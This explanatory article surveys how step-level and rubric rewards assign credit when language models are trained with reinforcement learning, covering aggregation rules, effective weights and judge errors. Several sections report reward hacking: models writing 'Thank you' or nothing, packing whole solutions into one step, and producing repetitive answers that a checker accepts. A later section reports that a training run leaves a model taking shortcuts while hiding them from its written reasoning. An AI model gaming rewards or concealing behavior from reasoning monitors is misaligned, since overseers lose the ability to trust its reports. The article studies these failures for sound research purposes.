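Credit for a reasoning step depends on where the step begins and ends, what its score measures, and how the training program combines the scores. Some researchers score a step by whether it is correct. Others estimate the chance of reaching a right answer after the step, or how much the step changed that chance. A sentence that is true but unhelpful can receive full credit, half credit or none, depending on the method. If the program adds up the step scores, a model can raise its total by writing more steps.

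### Who decides where a step ends?

Early work treated each line of the model's solution as one step. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) did this for grade-school problems, and Lightman and colleagues later did the same for harder ones. Researchers taught the model the format, but the model chose how much to put on each line.

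Suppose a problem asks how many pencils Mia has left after buying 5 boxes of 12 and giving away 7. A model can write "5 × 12 − 7 = 53" on one line, or "5 × 12 = 60" and "60 − 7 = 53" on two. If every line scores 0.9, splitting the calculation raises the sum of the scores from 0.9 to 1.8 and lowers their product from 0.9 to 0.81, while the minimum stays at 0.9.

With a well-calibrated process reward model, which scores individual steps, the product of the scores would depend less on how a line is split into steps. If the model gave the single line a 90 percent chance of being correct, it should give each half about 95 percent, and 0.95 × 0.95 is about 0.90. The sum of the scores would still more than double, from 0.90 to about 1.90.

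### Is the step correct?

Uesato and colleagues asked people to find the first step with a major mistake, meaning a step that stated something false or that the model would have to undo to reach the right answer. Every step before it got the label "correct," and that step and all later ones got the label "incorrect." If the model writes "5 × 12 = 50" and then "50 − 7 = 43," the subtraction is sound but still counts as incorrect, because the label describes the whole solution so far.

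Lightman and colleagues instead stopped labeling at the first error, so later steps got no label. They wanted a fair comparison with outcome supervision. Under this rule, both kinds of feedback show whether a solution contains a mistake, and process supervision adds only the location of the first one. Stopping early also limited the labelers' work.

The labelers' instructions defined the neutral label in more detail than the main paper did. A neutral step is correct, reasonable and easy to verify. A positive step must also make progress toward the solution, and all other steps are negative. In an early phase, labelers chose among alternative next steps or wrote their own, and some solutions got stuck in "endless sequences of neutral steps" that sounded sensible but made no progress.

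How much credit neutral steps received hardly affected accuracy. For each test problem, Lightman and colleagues used the scores to pick one of 1,860 solutions. When they multiplied the step scores, the chosen solution was right 78.2 percent of the time if neutral steps counted as positive and 77.4 percent if they counted as negative. When they used the lowest step score instead, the figures were 77.6 and 77.8 percent. But the model that wrote the solutions was not learning from these scores, so it could not respond by producing more neutral steps.

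These labels also favor reasoning that is easy to check. Under Lightman and colleagues' instructions, labelers mark a correct calculation negative if they can't easily verify it. *VersaPRM* (2025), which extends step scoring beyond mathematics, similarly marks a step "bad" if checking it takes extensive effort. Its middle label, "OK," covers correct steps that add little, including encouragement such as "Good job!" A designer may have good reasons to prefer steps that are easy to check, but ease of checking is separate from correctness.

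People also disagree about what counts as a mistake. Uesato and colleagues measured how often solutions with a correct final answer contained a faulty step. For one model, the average rate was 12.4 percent. It was 2.1 percent when they counted only solutions in which both raters found an error, and 22.8 percent when one rater was enough.

That model had learned from a few examples and then from final answers alone. Another model, which first imitated human-written solutions and then trained on step labels, had a rate of 3.8 percent. Uesato and colleagues conclude that sound reasoning requires feedback on the steps, or a reward model that imitates such feedback. However, a third model imitated the human solutions and then trained only on final answers, and its rate was 3.7 percent. (A reward model helped choose the final solution in all three cases.) Much of the benefit may therefore have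 come from imitating good solutions rather than rewarding individual steps.

### How likely is a right answer from here?

Human labels are expensive, so Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, scored steps automatically. They defined the quality of a step as its potential to lead to the right answer. To measure it, they had a second language model continue the solution from that step eight times and a program check the eight answers. The *soft* score is the share of answers that are right. The *hard* score is 1 if any answer is right and 0 otherwise.

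The hard score depends heavily on the number of attempts. If the second model succeeds 10 percent of the time from a given step, the chance of at least one success is 57 percent in eight attempts and more than 99 percent in 64. Wang, Li and colleagues nevertheless trained their reward model on hard scores, because these fit easily into ordinary language-model training.

Both scores also depend on the second model's ability. A false step can earn credit if that model corrects it, and a correct step toward a difficult proof can earn nothing if the model never finishes the proof.

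The method gave modest gains as a training signal. Wang, Li and colleagues rewarded the model Mistral-7B at the end of each step, using a process reward model trained on the hard scores. Mistral-7B's accuracy rose from 77.9 to 84.1 percent on grade-school problems and from 28.6 to 33.0 percent on harder ones. When trained with a reward model that scored only the finished solution, it reached 81.8 and 31.3 percent.

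### How much did the step help?

A high chance of success after a step may owe nothing to the step itself. Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Rewarding Progress*, therefore score the change:

credit for a step = chance of success after it − chance of success before it

They measure both chances with a helper model they call the *prover*. Suppose the prover solves Mia's problem in four of eight attempts starting from the question alone. A model then writes the three steps below, and the prover tries to finish the solution after each one. The last row shows what happens if the second step is wrong.

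| Step | Human label | Hard score | Soft score | Change in chance |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| "Mia has 5 boxes of 12 and gives away 7." | Neutral | 1 | 0.50 | 0 |
| "5 × 12 = 60" | Positive | 1 | 0.75 | +0.25 |
| "60 − 7 = 53" | Positive | 1 | 1.00 | +0.25 |
| *Instead of step two:* "5 × 12 = 50" | Negative | 1 | 0.125 | −0.375 |

The first step is correct but doesn't help solve the problem. Under human labels it earns 1 or 0, depending on how the researchers count neutral steps. Its soft score is 0.50 because the problem already had a 50% chance of being solved. It earns 0 when steps are scored by how much they change that chance, since the chance stays the same. The wrong multiplication gets a full hard score because one of the eight attempts that continued from it still reached the correct answer.

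Setlur and colleagues observed the problem with the first step in practice. When they trained a model using a strong prover's raw chance of success as the reward, the model learned only to rephrase the question. A strong prover can solve the problem from a restatement, so a restatement earns nearly full credit.

Because each step is scored by how much it changes the prover's chance of success, the total also doesn't depend on how finely the model divides its solution. If the second step took two lines, which raised the chance first to 0.60 and then to 0.75, they would earn 0.10 and 0.15, still a total of 0.25. The prover's chance of success acts as the potential in potential-based shaping, but Setlur and colleagues credit each step only with its own change, not later ones, so the guarantee of potential-based shaping doesn't carry over.

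The choice of prover now sets the weights. One option is a *best-of-K* prover, which makes K attempts and succeeds if any of them is right. If a single attempt succeeds with probability p, the prover succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)ᴷ. Suppose a step raises p from 0.10 to 0.30:

| Prover | Chance before | Chance after | Credit |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| One attempt | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Best of 4 | 0.34 | 0.76 | 0.42 |
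| Best of 32 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.03 |

Before rounding, the step earns about 12 times as much credit with the best-of-4 prover as with the best-of-32 one. A prover that almost always succeeds or almost always fails doesn't distinguish good steps from bad ones. Using the learning model as its own prover adds nothing, because ordinary training on final answers already estimates the same changes.

Setlur and colleagues tested this with Google's 2-billion- and 9-billion-parameter Gemma models, adding the change in the chance of success to a reward for the final answer. Accuracy was more than 7 percent higher than with the final-answer reward alone, and the smaller model reached a given accuracy with about a sixth of the training samples. The best prover for training either model was the smaller one before reinforcement learning. A prover can therefore be worse at mathematics than the model it helps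 to train, as long as it succeeds more often after good steps than after bad ones.

### Sum, product or minimum

The step scores still have to be converted into a training signal. The table compares four answers to Mia's problem, with invented scores for how likely each step is to be correct. The short solution has steps scored 0.95, 0.90 and 0.90. The padded solutions restate the question four more times, with each restatement scored 0.95, and the wrong one ends with a step scored 0.10.

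| Answer | Steps | Sum | Product | Minimum |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Short and right | 3 | 2.75 | 0.77 | 0.90 |
| Padded and right | 7 | 6.55 | 0.63 | 0.90 |
| Padded and wrong | 7 | 5.75 | 0.07 | 0.10 |
| "Thank you." | 1 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |

Under the sum, the padded wrong answer earns more than twice as much as the short right one. The product and the minimum correct this. The product also penalizes padding, and Lightman and colleagues acknowledge that it slightly disfavors long solutions. But if a reward model gives a polite remark a high score because it contains no error, "Thank you." scores highest under both rules.

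*Stop Summation* (Cheng, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) reports both kinds of failure. Reinforcement learning usually credits an action with its own reward plus all later ones. In one of the paper's examples, a model wrote three planning steps and then six solution steps that went wrong. The process reward model correctly gave the wrong steps negative scores. But after summation, the planning steps had totals of 2.54, 1.57 and 0.82, while all six solution steps had negative totals. Training on these totals teaches the model to plan without solving the problem.

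Their alternative credits each step up to and including the worst one with the lowest score in the solution, and gives later steps zero. Suppose four steps score 0.9, 0.8, −0.7 and 0.6. The usual sums are 1.6, 0.7, −0.1 and 0.6, so training strongly encourages the opening that led to the error. The minimum rule gives −0.7, −0.7, −0.7 and 0. In practice, Cheng and colleagues use a smooth version that multiplies each score by a weight, with the lowest scores getting the largest weights:

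weight of step i = e^(−rᵢ/T) / (e^(−r₁/T) + … + e^(−rₙ/T))

Here rᵢ is the score of step i, and a smaller T moves the result closer to the strict minimum.

Training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with sums collapsed after 25 updates. By the 80th, the model's average score on five mathematics tests had fallen from 39.5 percent before training to about 30 percent. With the minimum rule, training remained stable for more than 200 updates and the average reached 49.3 percent, close to the 48.3 percent from checking final answers alone. On one of the tests, the minimum rule reached the same accuracy as checking final answers in about 30 percent as many updates.

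The minimum rule delayed reward hacking but didn't prevent it. At about update 270, the process reward kept rising while the share of correct answers fell sharply. The model had learned to write "Thank you," "Happy Birthday" or nothing. The process reward model's score for each step didn't depend on whether anything came after it, so a harmless opening got a high score even when it was the whole answer.

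An earlier version of the method penalized answers with more steps because it compared each answer with the average reward per step. The model learned to write its entire solution as one enormous step, which left the process reward model with no separate steps to score.

Cheng and colleagues reduced the hacking by checking final answers on about 800 of the 8,000 training problems. Average accuracy rose 4 points to 53.3 percent, but nearly all of the gain came from one test, where accuracy rose from 60 to 82.5 percent. Adding these checks also helped two other models, by 2 and 3 points. The checks did not fully prevent hacking, however. When the researchers doubled the process rewards in another run, the model began producing long, repetitive answers that the checker accepted as correct, and training collapsed within five updates.

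### Why DeepSeek dropped process rewards

DeepSeek, whose researchers had helped write *Math-Shepherd*, chose not to use process reward models for its reasoning model R1. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) lists them among its unsuccessful attempts and gives three reasons. First, small steps are hard to define in general reasoning. Second, it is hard to tell whether an intermediate step is correct, because automatic labels may be poor and human labels don't scale. Third, a learned reward model leads to reward hacking, and retraining it takes more computation and complicates the system. DeepSeek still found such models useful for ranking finished answers and guiding a search, but didn't think their benefit in large-scale training justified the extra computation.

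Cheng and colleagues' results support the third reason but qualify it. Their process rewards did eventually fail when used alone, but much of the early damage came from adding up the scores. Setlur and colleagues' results suggest that the second problem is partly avoidable, because a step can be useful for training even if no one can verify that it is correct. Neither paper solves the first problem, since both tested mathematics, where line breaks divide the steps acceptably well.

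Researchers still use process rewards, but more cautiously. *VeriGate* (2026) warns that relying on them as the main reward is "problematic" because models learn to exploit systematic errors in the scores. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) replaces the learned scorer with programs that check whether each step returns the expected type of result. These checks need no labels and are hard to fool, but checking that a step returned a date, for example, doesn't show that the date is correct.

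Other projects score steps in tasks outside mathematics, and these steps can fail in more ways. *PRO-Step* (2026) trains a model to judge steps that search for documents and reason about them. Each step must be logical and supported by the search results, and the model writes out its reasons before giving a verdict. *BioPRM* (2026) predicts a verdict on each step of a laboratory protocol, the type of error, and a separate verdict on the whole protocol.

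### Rubric items for individual steps

A rubric can also supply the step scores. In *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning*, Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026) first measured how often a single score for the whole answer misjudges individual steps. They had a judge assess each step in 1,000 solutions by the model Qwen3-8B. The judge found that 18.2 percent of the steps were wrong in solutions with a right answer, and that 49.9 percent were correct in solutions with a wrong answer. Ordinary training would discourage those correct steps along with the wrong ones.

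The SRaR method has the model write a numbered heading for each step. A judge then decides whether the solution meets each rubric item and which step the item applies to. The items come in three types, each with a fixed total: 0.8 for standard good practice, −1.0 for known mistakes and 1.0 for unusual insight. Items of the same type share that total equally, so a longer list doesn't increase it.

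Suppose the scoring for a problem lists four good practices, worth 0.2 each, and two mistakes, worth −0.5 each. In one solution, step 2 follows one good practice but makes one mistake, so it totals −0.3. In three other solutions, step 2 follows the practice and earns 0.2. When the program compares these four totals the way GRPO compares whole answers, the faulty step gets −1.73 and the others get +0.58 each. The program applies each number only to the words in that step and adds it to the usual advantage for a right or wrong final answer.

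Qwen3-8B averaged 72.5 percent on six mathematics tests with SRaR and 69.0 percent with a rubric that gave one score to the whole answer, as in Gunjal and colleagues' method. The larger Qwen3-32B averaged 75.8 percent with SRaR and 73.1 percent with the whole-answer rubric. On 30 competition problems, SRaR produced 14 right answers, and every step was sound in all of them. The whole-answer rubric produced 12, of which 10 had sound steps. These counts are too small to show much about the quality of the reasoning.

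SRaR also reduced looping, in which a model keeps rechecking or rewriting its steps, from 48.1 to 26.5 percent of answers. Xie and colleagues attribute the looping to the whole-answer rubric, which rewarded visible effort. But the untrained model already looped in 56.8 percent of answers by the same test, so the rubric didn't cause all of it. The rubric did change the form of the looping, as phrases of self-correction rose from about 1 per answer before training to 25 with the whole-answer rubric and 15 with SRaR.

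Without the comparison between solutions, the average fell to 56.8 percent and the model put all its reasoning into a single step, much as one of Cheng and colleagues' models had. But SRaR compares steps by number, even though step 2 of one solution may set up an equation while step 2 of another checks the answer. *FaithMed* (2026), which scores medical reasoning against rubrics, instead compares steps that followed similar evidence and observations. This seems fairer, though someone has to decide which situations are similar.

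The minimum rule trained models successfully, although Xie and colleagues' figure of 49.9 percent might seem to count against it. The rule discourages every step up to the worst one, including correct ones. It may still work because a good opening also appears in successful solutions, where it earns credit, so training on many solutions can partly cancel the unfair penalties. If so, scoring each step separately would matter most on long problems that the model rarely solves. SRaR's results fit this, with an advantage over the whole-answer rubric of 0.7 points on the easiest fifth of one test and 13.4 on the hardest.

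### When the penalty falls on what the model writes

Lightman and colleagues argued that process supervision is safer than outcome supervision because it directly rewards reasoning that people endorse. A training run at Google shows a limit to this argument. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) reports that a penalty for shortcuts was mistakenly applied to the model's written reasoning during the run. Shortcuts the model openly discussed fell by 61 percent, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent.

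A model could avoid the penalty either by no longer taking the shortcut or by no longer writing about it. Someone who read only the reasoning would have seen a large improvement and overestimated how much the behavior had changed. Google cites the incident as an example of why it doesn't penalize what its models write in their reasoning.

The effect of scoring a written step still depends on what the step does. In Mia's problem, the line "5 × 12 = 60" is part of the calculation, and a model that leaves it out has to do the multiplication some other way. A sentence such as "I'll just make the test pass" only describes what the model is about to do. The model can drop that sentence and still take the shortcut, so it can easily avoid a penalty on the sentence without behaving any better.

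Xie and colleagues ran the Qwen3 models in a mode without separate private reasoning, so the numbered steps they scored were the solution itself. For an agent that writes software, a designer could penalize shortcuts in the agent's actions, for example by checking whether it altered the tests, and leave its reasoning unscored. Training would then give the model less incentive to leave shortcuts out of its reasoning, so the reasoning would remain useful as evidence of them.

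## Why do stated weights differ from the weights that act in training?

A criterion affects training only when answers score differently on it. Suppose a rubric gives criterion A a weight of 0.8 and criterion B a weight of 0.2, and a model writes four answers to one question. All four meet A and two meet B, so the rewards are 1, 1, 0.8 and 0.8. The group's mean is 0.9 and its standard deviation is 0.1, so GRPO gives the answers advantages of +1, +1, −1 and −1.

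The advantages would be the same if B were the only criterion in the rubric. What the model learns from this question depends entirely on B, even though A has four-fifths of the stated weight. Cutting B's weight to 0.05 wouldn't change the advantages, because the standard deviation would shrink in proportion. A criterion's actual influence on learning, its *effective weight*, varies from question to question and changes as the model improves, while its stated weight stays the same.

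### An old result from educational testing

Schools had this problem long before language models did. NEPC, an education policy center at the University of Colorado, gives the example of a district that bases half of each teacher's rating on students' test gains and half on classroom observation. If every teacher gets the same observation score, test gains account for all the differences between teachers' ratings, so their effective weight is 100 percent even though their stated weight is 50 percent. *Nominal and Effective Weights of Composite Accountability Ratings* (Shear and Nath, 2024) applies the same distinction to Colorado's ratings of whole schools.

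The general result was already familiar in 1970, when Wang and Stanley reviewed research on weighting tests. A component's influence on a total depends on its stated weight, on how much its scores vary, and on how they correlate with the other components. One common measure of that influence is

effective share of criterion k = wₖ × covariance(cₖ, total) / variance(total)

When a fraction p of the answers meet a yes-or-no criterion, the variance of that criterion's score is p(1 − p), which is largest when p is one-half and zero when all or none of the answers meet it. If two uncorrelated criteria have equal weights, but 8 of 16 answers meet the first and 15 meet the second, their effective shares of the total score's variance are 81 and 19 percent.

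Correlation can even make a share negative. Suppose a model writes four replies about chest pain, and the two with the better medical content are full of jargon:

| Criterion | Stated share | Replies 1 and 2 | Replies 3 and 4 | Effective share |
|---|---:|---|---|---:|
| Advises calling an ambulance | 50% | Yes | No | 83% |
| Lists other warning signs | 30% | Yes | No | 50% |
| Uses plain language | 20% | No | Yes | −33% |

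The first two replies score 0.8 and the others 0.2, so training makes jargon more likely. The scores follow the stated weights exactly, but someone who read only the rubric would expect training to make replies plainer, because the rubric gives points for plain language.

These shares follow one of several conventions. *What Differential Weighting of Subsets of Items Does and Does Not Accomplish* (Carlson, 2014) shows that a component's own contribution to the variation in a total is unambiguously defined only if the components are uncorrelated. In the table, the ambulance advice and the warning signs always appear together, so we can't tell from the data which of them produced the advantage.

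### Criteria that every answer passes or fails

A criterion is *saturated* when every answer in a group meets it and *unreachable* when none does. Either kind adds the same amount to every reward in the group, so it cancels out when those rewards are compared. *Not Every Rubric Teaches Equally* (Tyagi, Guo and colleagues, 2026) measured how common such criteria are, using two untrained models' answers to 1,300 questions, some from HealthBench and some about images. Between 17 and 26 percent of the criteria were saturated, and between 20 and 33 percent were unreachable.

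The human weights were almost no help in predicting which criteria produced a signal. About half of the highest-weighted criteria produced none, and a criterion's weight was essentially uncorrelated with how much the answers varied on it. In each category, 45 to 51 percent of the stated weight went to criteria that could not teach the model anything at that point.

That figure doesn't mean half the learning was lost. In the opening example, B still produces full-size advantages even though 80 percent of the weight is on a saturated criterion. The damage is less direct. If a rubric divides its weight among categories, a saturated criterion leaves little of its category's share for the other criteria there. An unreachable criterion can be the most important one in the rubric, but the model can't learn it at any weight until at least one answer gets it right.

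Splitting a saturated criterion can restore some signal. In *RuACT* (2026), a model proposes narrower versions of the criterion, and the program keeps up to three that some answers pass and others fail. The original and new criteria share the original weight. For example, if every chest-pain reply lists warning signs, part of the 3 points for that list could depend on mentioning pain that spreads to the arm. The total is still 3 points, but a model has decided which details of the list affect the score.

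### POW3R: human weights with adjustable factors

Tyagi and colleagues' method, POW3R, keeps the human weights for evaluation and adjusts them for training. It multiplies each criterion's weight by a factor that starts at 1 and stays between 0.67 and 1.5. The factor rises if the model's answers to a question vary more on that criterion than on others in the same category, and falls if they vary less. POW3R then rescales the weights within each category so that every category counts equally.

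In the opening example, with both criteria in one category, the largest adjustment would raise B's share of the weight from 20 to 36 percent. The rewards would be further apart, but the advantages would still be +1 and −1 because GRPO divides by the spread. Tyagi and colleagues report that POW3R widened the average spread by 25 to 37 percent, but a wider spread alone adds no learning unless the totals were tied before.

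The factors can change the balance among criteria that vary. Suppose one category contains a saturated criterion with a weight of 4 and a varying one with a weight of 1, while a second category contains a single varying criterion. If the categories count equally, the two varying criteria make up 10 and 50 percent of the reward. The largest adjustment raises the first to 18 percent and leaves the second at 50, which nearly doubles the first criterion's influence relative to the second.

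The table compares an ordinary weighted sum, a version that only gives the categories equal shares, and POW3R. All scores use the original human weights except in the second row, which shows the proportion of answers that met every required criterion.

| Model and test | Weighted sum | Equal categories | POW3R |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen3-VL-4B, image questions | 47.1% | 47.9% | 48.8% |
| The same, all required criteria met | 17.9% | 18.7% | 20.2% |
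| Qwen3-4B, HealthBench | 29.6% | 30.5% | 32.7% |
| Qwen3-8B, HealthBench | 29.9% | 30.7% | 31.5% |
| Gemma 3 4B, HealthBench | 25.4% | 27.1% | 28.1% |

POW3R had the best result in 24 of 30 comparisons, including some on tests it wasn't trained for. Its gains were modest but consistent. Roughly 30 to 60 percent of each gain over the weighted sum came from balancing the categories. A reward given only for meeting every required criterion left the models within 0.2 points of where they started, so some partial credit was necessary here.

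Tyagi and colleagues also report that POW3R reached given scores in 2.5 to 4 times fewer training steps. It is unclear how the factors could have caused this. They change only after an epoch, normally a full pass through the training data, and until then POW3R gives the same rewards as the equal-category version. But POW3R was already ahead on the image questions at step 83, when the model would have seen at most about 2,700 of the 8,000 training tasks under the published batch settings.

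### When the judge can't tell

A criterion also loses influence if the judge has trouble telling whether an answer meets it. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (Fan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines a criterion's *reward gain* as the judge's average score for answers that truly meet it minus its average score for answers that don't. On average, the criterion's effective weight is its stated weight multiplied by its gain.

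Suppose a chest-pain rubric gives 5 points for advising an ambulance and 3 for listing warning signs, and a judge scores each criterion from 0 to 1. The ambulance advice can be worded in many ways, so the judge averages 0.7 when it is present and 0.3 when it is absent. The list of warning signs is easier to spot, so the averages are 0.95 and 0.05. Including the ambulance advice then raises the average reward by 5 × 0.4 = 2.0 points, while including the warning signs raises it by 3 × 0.9 = 2.7. The warning signs therefore count for more in training, even though their stated weight is lower.

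Yes-or-no verdicts have gains too. If the judge says yes to 90 percent of the answers that meet a criterion and to 20 percent of those that don't, the gain is the difference, 0.7. Fan and colleagues found an average gain of about 0.7 for the small judge Mistral-7B, but the gains varied widely between criteria.

Trying to fix this by rescaling the scores so that every criterion has the same gain can make the rewards rank answers less accurately. Fan and colleagues rescaled scores this way, using labels that showed which criteria each answer really met. They measured how often the rewards correctly ordered a whole group of answers by the number of criteria met. With Mistral-7B's raw scores on one dataset, rescaling lowered this rate from 75.30 to 70.26 percent. With a stronger judge on another dataset, the rate fell from 36.99 to 21.95 percent. With yes-or-no verdicts, it changed by only about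 0.7 points, up or down.

Rescaling fails partly because it magnifies the judge's errors. If scores for a criterion typically stray from their averages by 0.1 and the gain is 0.2, dividing by the gain increases the typical error to 0.5. With a gain of 0.8, the error becomes 0.125. Unequal gains therefore help somewhat by reducing the influence of criteria that the judge can barely assess, although this is harmful when the better answer's strengths lie in those criteria. The original scores ranked 99.00 percent of pairs correctly when the imbalance favored the better answer, and 86.44 percent when it favored the worse one.

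Fan and colleagues' alternative limits how far apart two answers' scores can be on any one criterion, using a range estimated from the group. This raised the earlier figure of 75.30 percent to 77.22 percent. The effect on training was larger: Mistral-7B scored 43.32 on a writing test before training, 45.83 after training on raw scores, and 52.24 after training on the limited scores.

The next experiment tested the weights themselves. In one dataset, the official weights are 3 for criteria labeled hard and 1 for those labeled soft. Compared with equal weights, using these weights in the reward raised accuracy in four of ten settings, lowered it in four and made no difference in two, even though the correct ranking in this test came from the same official weights. The changes were small, from a loss of 1.0 point to a gain of 1.7. The official weights helped with both judges when the verdicts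 were yes or no, as they are in most rubric training, so the disappointing results concern more finely graded scores.

Another approach deliberately gives less weight to uncertain verdicts. In *Rubric Judgments Lack Uncertainty*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) ask the judge about each criterion in six differently worded prompts, and give the criterion less weight the more the verdicts disagree. They calibrate the weights on about 2,000 verdicts with known answers and report better agreement with human preferences on five tests.

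Qualities that are hard to judge get less weight. Pan and colleagues note that format checks are usually clear-cut, while tone and helpfulness are more subjective. Their formula contains no measure of importance, so a rubric for comforting a grieving person could end up weighting paragraph length above kindness. The formula also recalculates the weights for each answer, so a model trained this way could raise its score by making its failures harder to recognize. Suppose an answer passes a format check and fails on tone. If confidence in both verdicts is equal, the answer scores 0.5. If its tone is ambiguous enough to cut the weight of the tone verdict to a third, it still fails on tone but scores 0.75.

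### Weights from difficulty alone

Some methods drop the human weights from the training reward altogether. Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, borrow a model from standardized testing, in which each question has a difficulty and a *discrimination*, meaning how sharply it separates strong candidates from weak ones. Applied to a rubric, the model is

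probability that an answer of quality z meets criterion j = Φ(aⱼ(z − bⱼ))

Here bⱼ is the criterion's difficulty, aⱼ is its discrimination, and Φ is the cumulative bell curve, which rises from 0 to 1. A network predicts aⱼ and bⱼ from the text of the question and the criterion, and learns from new verdicts during training. The reward is the quality z that best fits an answer's whole pattern of passes and failures, pulled slightly toward the average.

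In this model, if two criteria discriminate equally well, one that answers of a given quality meet half the time is about five times as informative as one they meet 98 percent of the time. The method can also give different rewards to answers that meet the same number of criteria. With all discriminations set equal, it did so for 83.3 percent of such pairs in medicine and 39.3 percent in science.

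The method assumes that all the criteria reflect one underlying quality. If well-written, accurate replies are no more likely than poor ones to mention the ambulance, the model gives that criterion a low discrimination, so it counts for little even though a physician gave it half the points. Yazdani and colleagues explicitly distinguish the points, which express how much a criterion should count, from their model's estimate of what a verdict reveals about the underlying quality.

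With Qwen3.5-4B, their reward raised the average share of criteria met on four tests by 1.7 points over the ordinary weighted sum. With two other models, it roughly matched the sum. Each result comes from a single training run. The measure also counts every criterion equally, so it can't show whether the answers improved when scored with the physicians' own weights.

Completion-focused weighting uses a simpler rule. Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *CompoWorld*, train agents on office tasks that span several programs, such as finding an overdue ticket in a database and then emailing the customer. The weight of each criterion is

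weight = 0.01 + (1 − share of attempts that met it)

The agent makes eight attempts at a task. A criterion that seven of them meet has a weight of 0.135, and one that a single attempt meets has a weight of 0.885, more than six times as much. A criterion that no attempt meets also has a large weight, but that weight cancels out, as it does for any unreachable criterion.

This rule suits tasks in which every requirement is necessary. Updating the ticket is useless if the customer never hears about it, so the requirement agents miss most often is the one that most often spoils the result. In a medical rubric, the same rule could give a minor detail that few replies include six times the weight of advice that seven in eight replies already contain. There is little evidence that the rule helps. Reinforcement learning with this reward added an average of 1.2 points on eight tests, while most of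 the 9.17-point total gain came from earlier training on successful examples.

### Does adaptive weighting respect the original judgment?

If one answer can meet every criterion, any set of positive weights favors that answer in the end, and adaptive weights mainly affect how the model learns to give it. It is harder when criteria conflict. Suppose a strict word limit leaves room in a chest-pain reply for either the ambulance advice or the list of warning signs, but not both. With the original weights of 5 and 3, the model learns to give the ambulance advice every time.

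Completion-focused weighting gives more weight to whichever item is rarer. If 70 percent of replies give the ambulance advice, that advice has a weight of 0.31 and the warning signs have a weight of 0.71, so training pushes the model toward warning signs. The two weights are equal only when half the replies leave out the ambulance, and training tends to settle there regardless of how important a physician considers each item. Multiplying each weight by the physician's points would move the balance only to five replies in eight. *CompoWorld* avoids such conflicts because its program first confirms that one attempt can meet every criterion.

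POW3R would keep the physician's preference in this case. When each reply meets exactly one of the two criteria, the criteria vary equally, so their factors are equal and the ratio stays at 5 to 3. But the ratio is only preserved within a category. If the ambulance advice and the warning signs both count as completeness and plain language counts as communication, weighting the two categories equally raises plain language from 20 to 50 percent of the reward and cuts the ambulance advice to 31 percent. A clear reply with neither medical item would then outscore one that only advises calling an ambulance.

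Other methods try to limit how the weights change. *Focal Reward* (2026) starts from the original weights and shifts them toward criteria with more room for improvement, keeping their total fixed. In *MetaRubric*, Fan and Yoon (2026) sort criteria into four classes: nice-to-have, should-have, must-have and things to avoid. Their program gives more weight to the groups that the model fails most often, but limits each change and preserves the order of the classes among comparable criteria. They want to "change emphasis, not what the rubric values."

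Even if the weights keep their order, their ratios can change. Suppose the four classes start with weights of 1, 2, 3 and 4. Fan and Yoon's limit lets each weight rise by up to a third or fall by up to a quarter, so a must-have can drop from 3 to 2.25 while a nice-to-have rises from 1 to 1.33. Two nice-to-haves can then make up for a missing must-have, which they couldn't do before.

| Method | Human weights in the training reward | What gives a criterion more influence |
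|---|---|---|
| Tyagi and colleagues (POW3R) | Yes, within each category | Answers vary more on it |
| *Focal Reward* | Yes, as the starting point | Answers have more room to improve on it |
| Fan and Yoon | Yes, by class of importance | The model fails its group more often |
| Pan and colleagues | No | The judge is more certain |
| Yazdani and colleagues | No | It reveals more about overall quality |
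| *CompoWorld* | No | Fewer attempts meet it |

Tyagi and colleagues' results offer some evidence that adaptive weights can stay consistent with the original human weights, since scores under the human weights went up. But a total can rise while the most important criterion gets worse. If the share of replies with the ambulance advice fell by 4 percentage points and the share with warning signs rose by 10 percentage points, the average score on the 10-point rubric would still rise by 0.1 points.

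Telling the two apart would take three measurements. Researchers could report how often answers meet each criterion before and after training, grouped by human weight, to reveal any loss on the criteria people weighted most heavily. They could also train one model on fixed weights and another on adaptive weights until neither improves, using questions whose criteria conflict. If both models settle on the same trade-offs, the adaptive weights only changed the speed of learning. Finally, they could collect pairs of answers that the two sets of weights rank differently and ask the rubric's writers which answer is better, without showing them the scores. Agreement with the adaptive weights would mean the writers' original numbers were a poor record of what they wanted, while agreement with the fixed weights would mean the method had replaced their judgment.

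## How have rubric rewards distorted what language models learn?

Rubric rewards have distorted training in two ways. Judges have given credit for things the answers didn't contain, and models have learned to earn points by adding material that made their answers worse. The clearest evidence comes from medicine, where trained models scored higher on rubrics but judges without a rubric preferred the untrained models' answers. In creative writing, however, the same kind of reward improved the answers.

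### Credit that the answer hasn't earned

Mahmoud and colleagues separated judge errors from faults in the rubric. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on questions from RubricHub, a large collection of model-written rubrics, using one of two judges. On medical criteria, the weaker judge, GPT-4o-mini, agreed with a panel of three leading models 83 percent of the time, and the stronger judge, GPT-OSS-120B, agreed 92 percent of the time. Every 25 training steps, the researchers calculated what share, by weight, of the criteria the model had just started to earn credit for were rejected by all three panel members.

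With the weaker judge, the share of new credit that was false rose from 39 to 65 percent on medical questions during training. With the stronger judge, it stayed between 15 and 21 percent. Larger learner models, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, showed the same rise under the weaker judge.

Across all the runs, the researchers found 53,447 false credits. In 36 percent of them, the answer met only part of a criterion that had several requirements. In 35 percent, the judge inferred something the answer never stated. In the rest, the answer was on the right topic but missed the specific point. The two judges made these errors in nearly the same proportions, although the weaker one made about seven times as many.

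Fan and Yoon tested whether judges would withdraw credit when the relevant content was removed. They took 1,000 answers that had earned credit for a criterion and had another model delete everything the criterion required. GPT-4o-mini still gave credit in 82.0 percent of cases, and the newer GPT-5.4-mini in 69.8 percent. In one example, a criterion required the model to ask where a patient lived, and the judge gave it credit for stating only that guidelines differ between regions.

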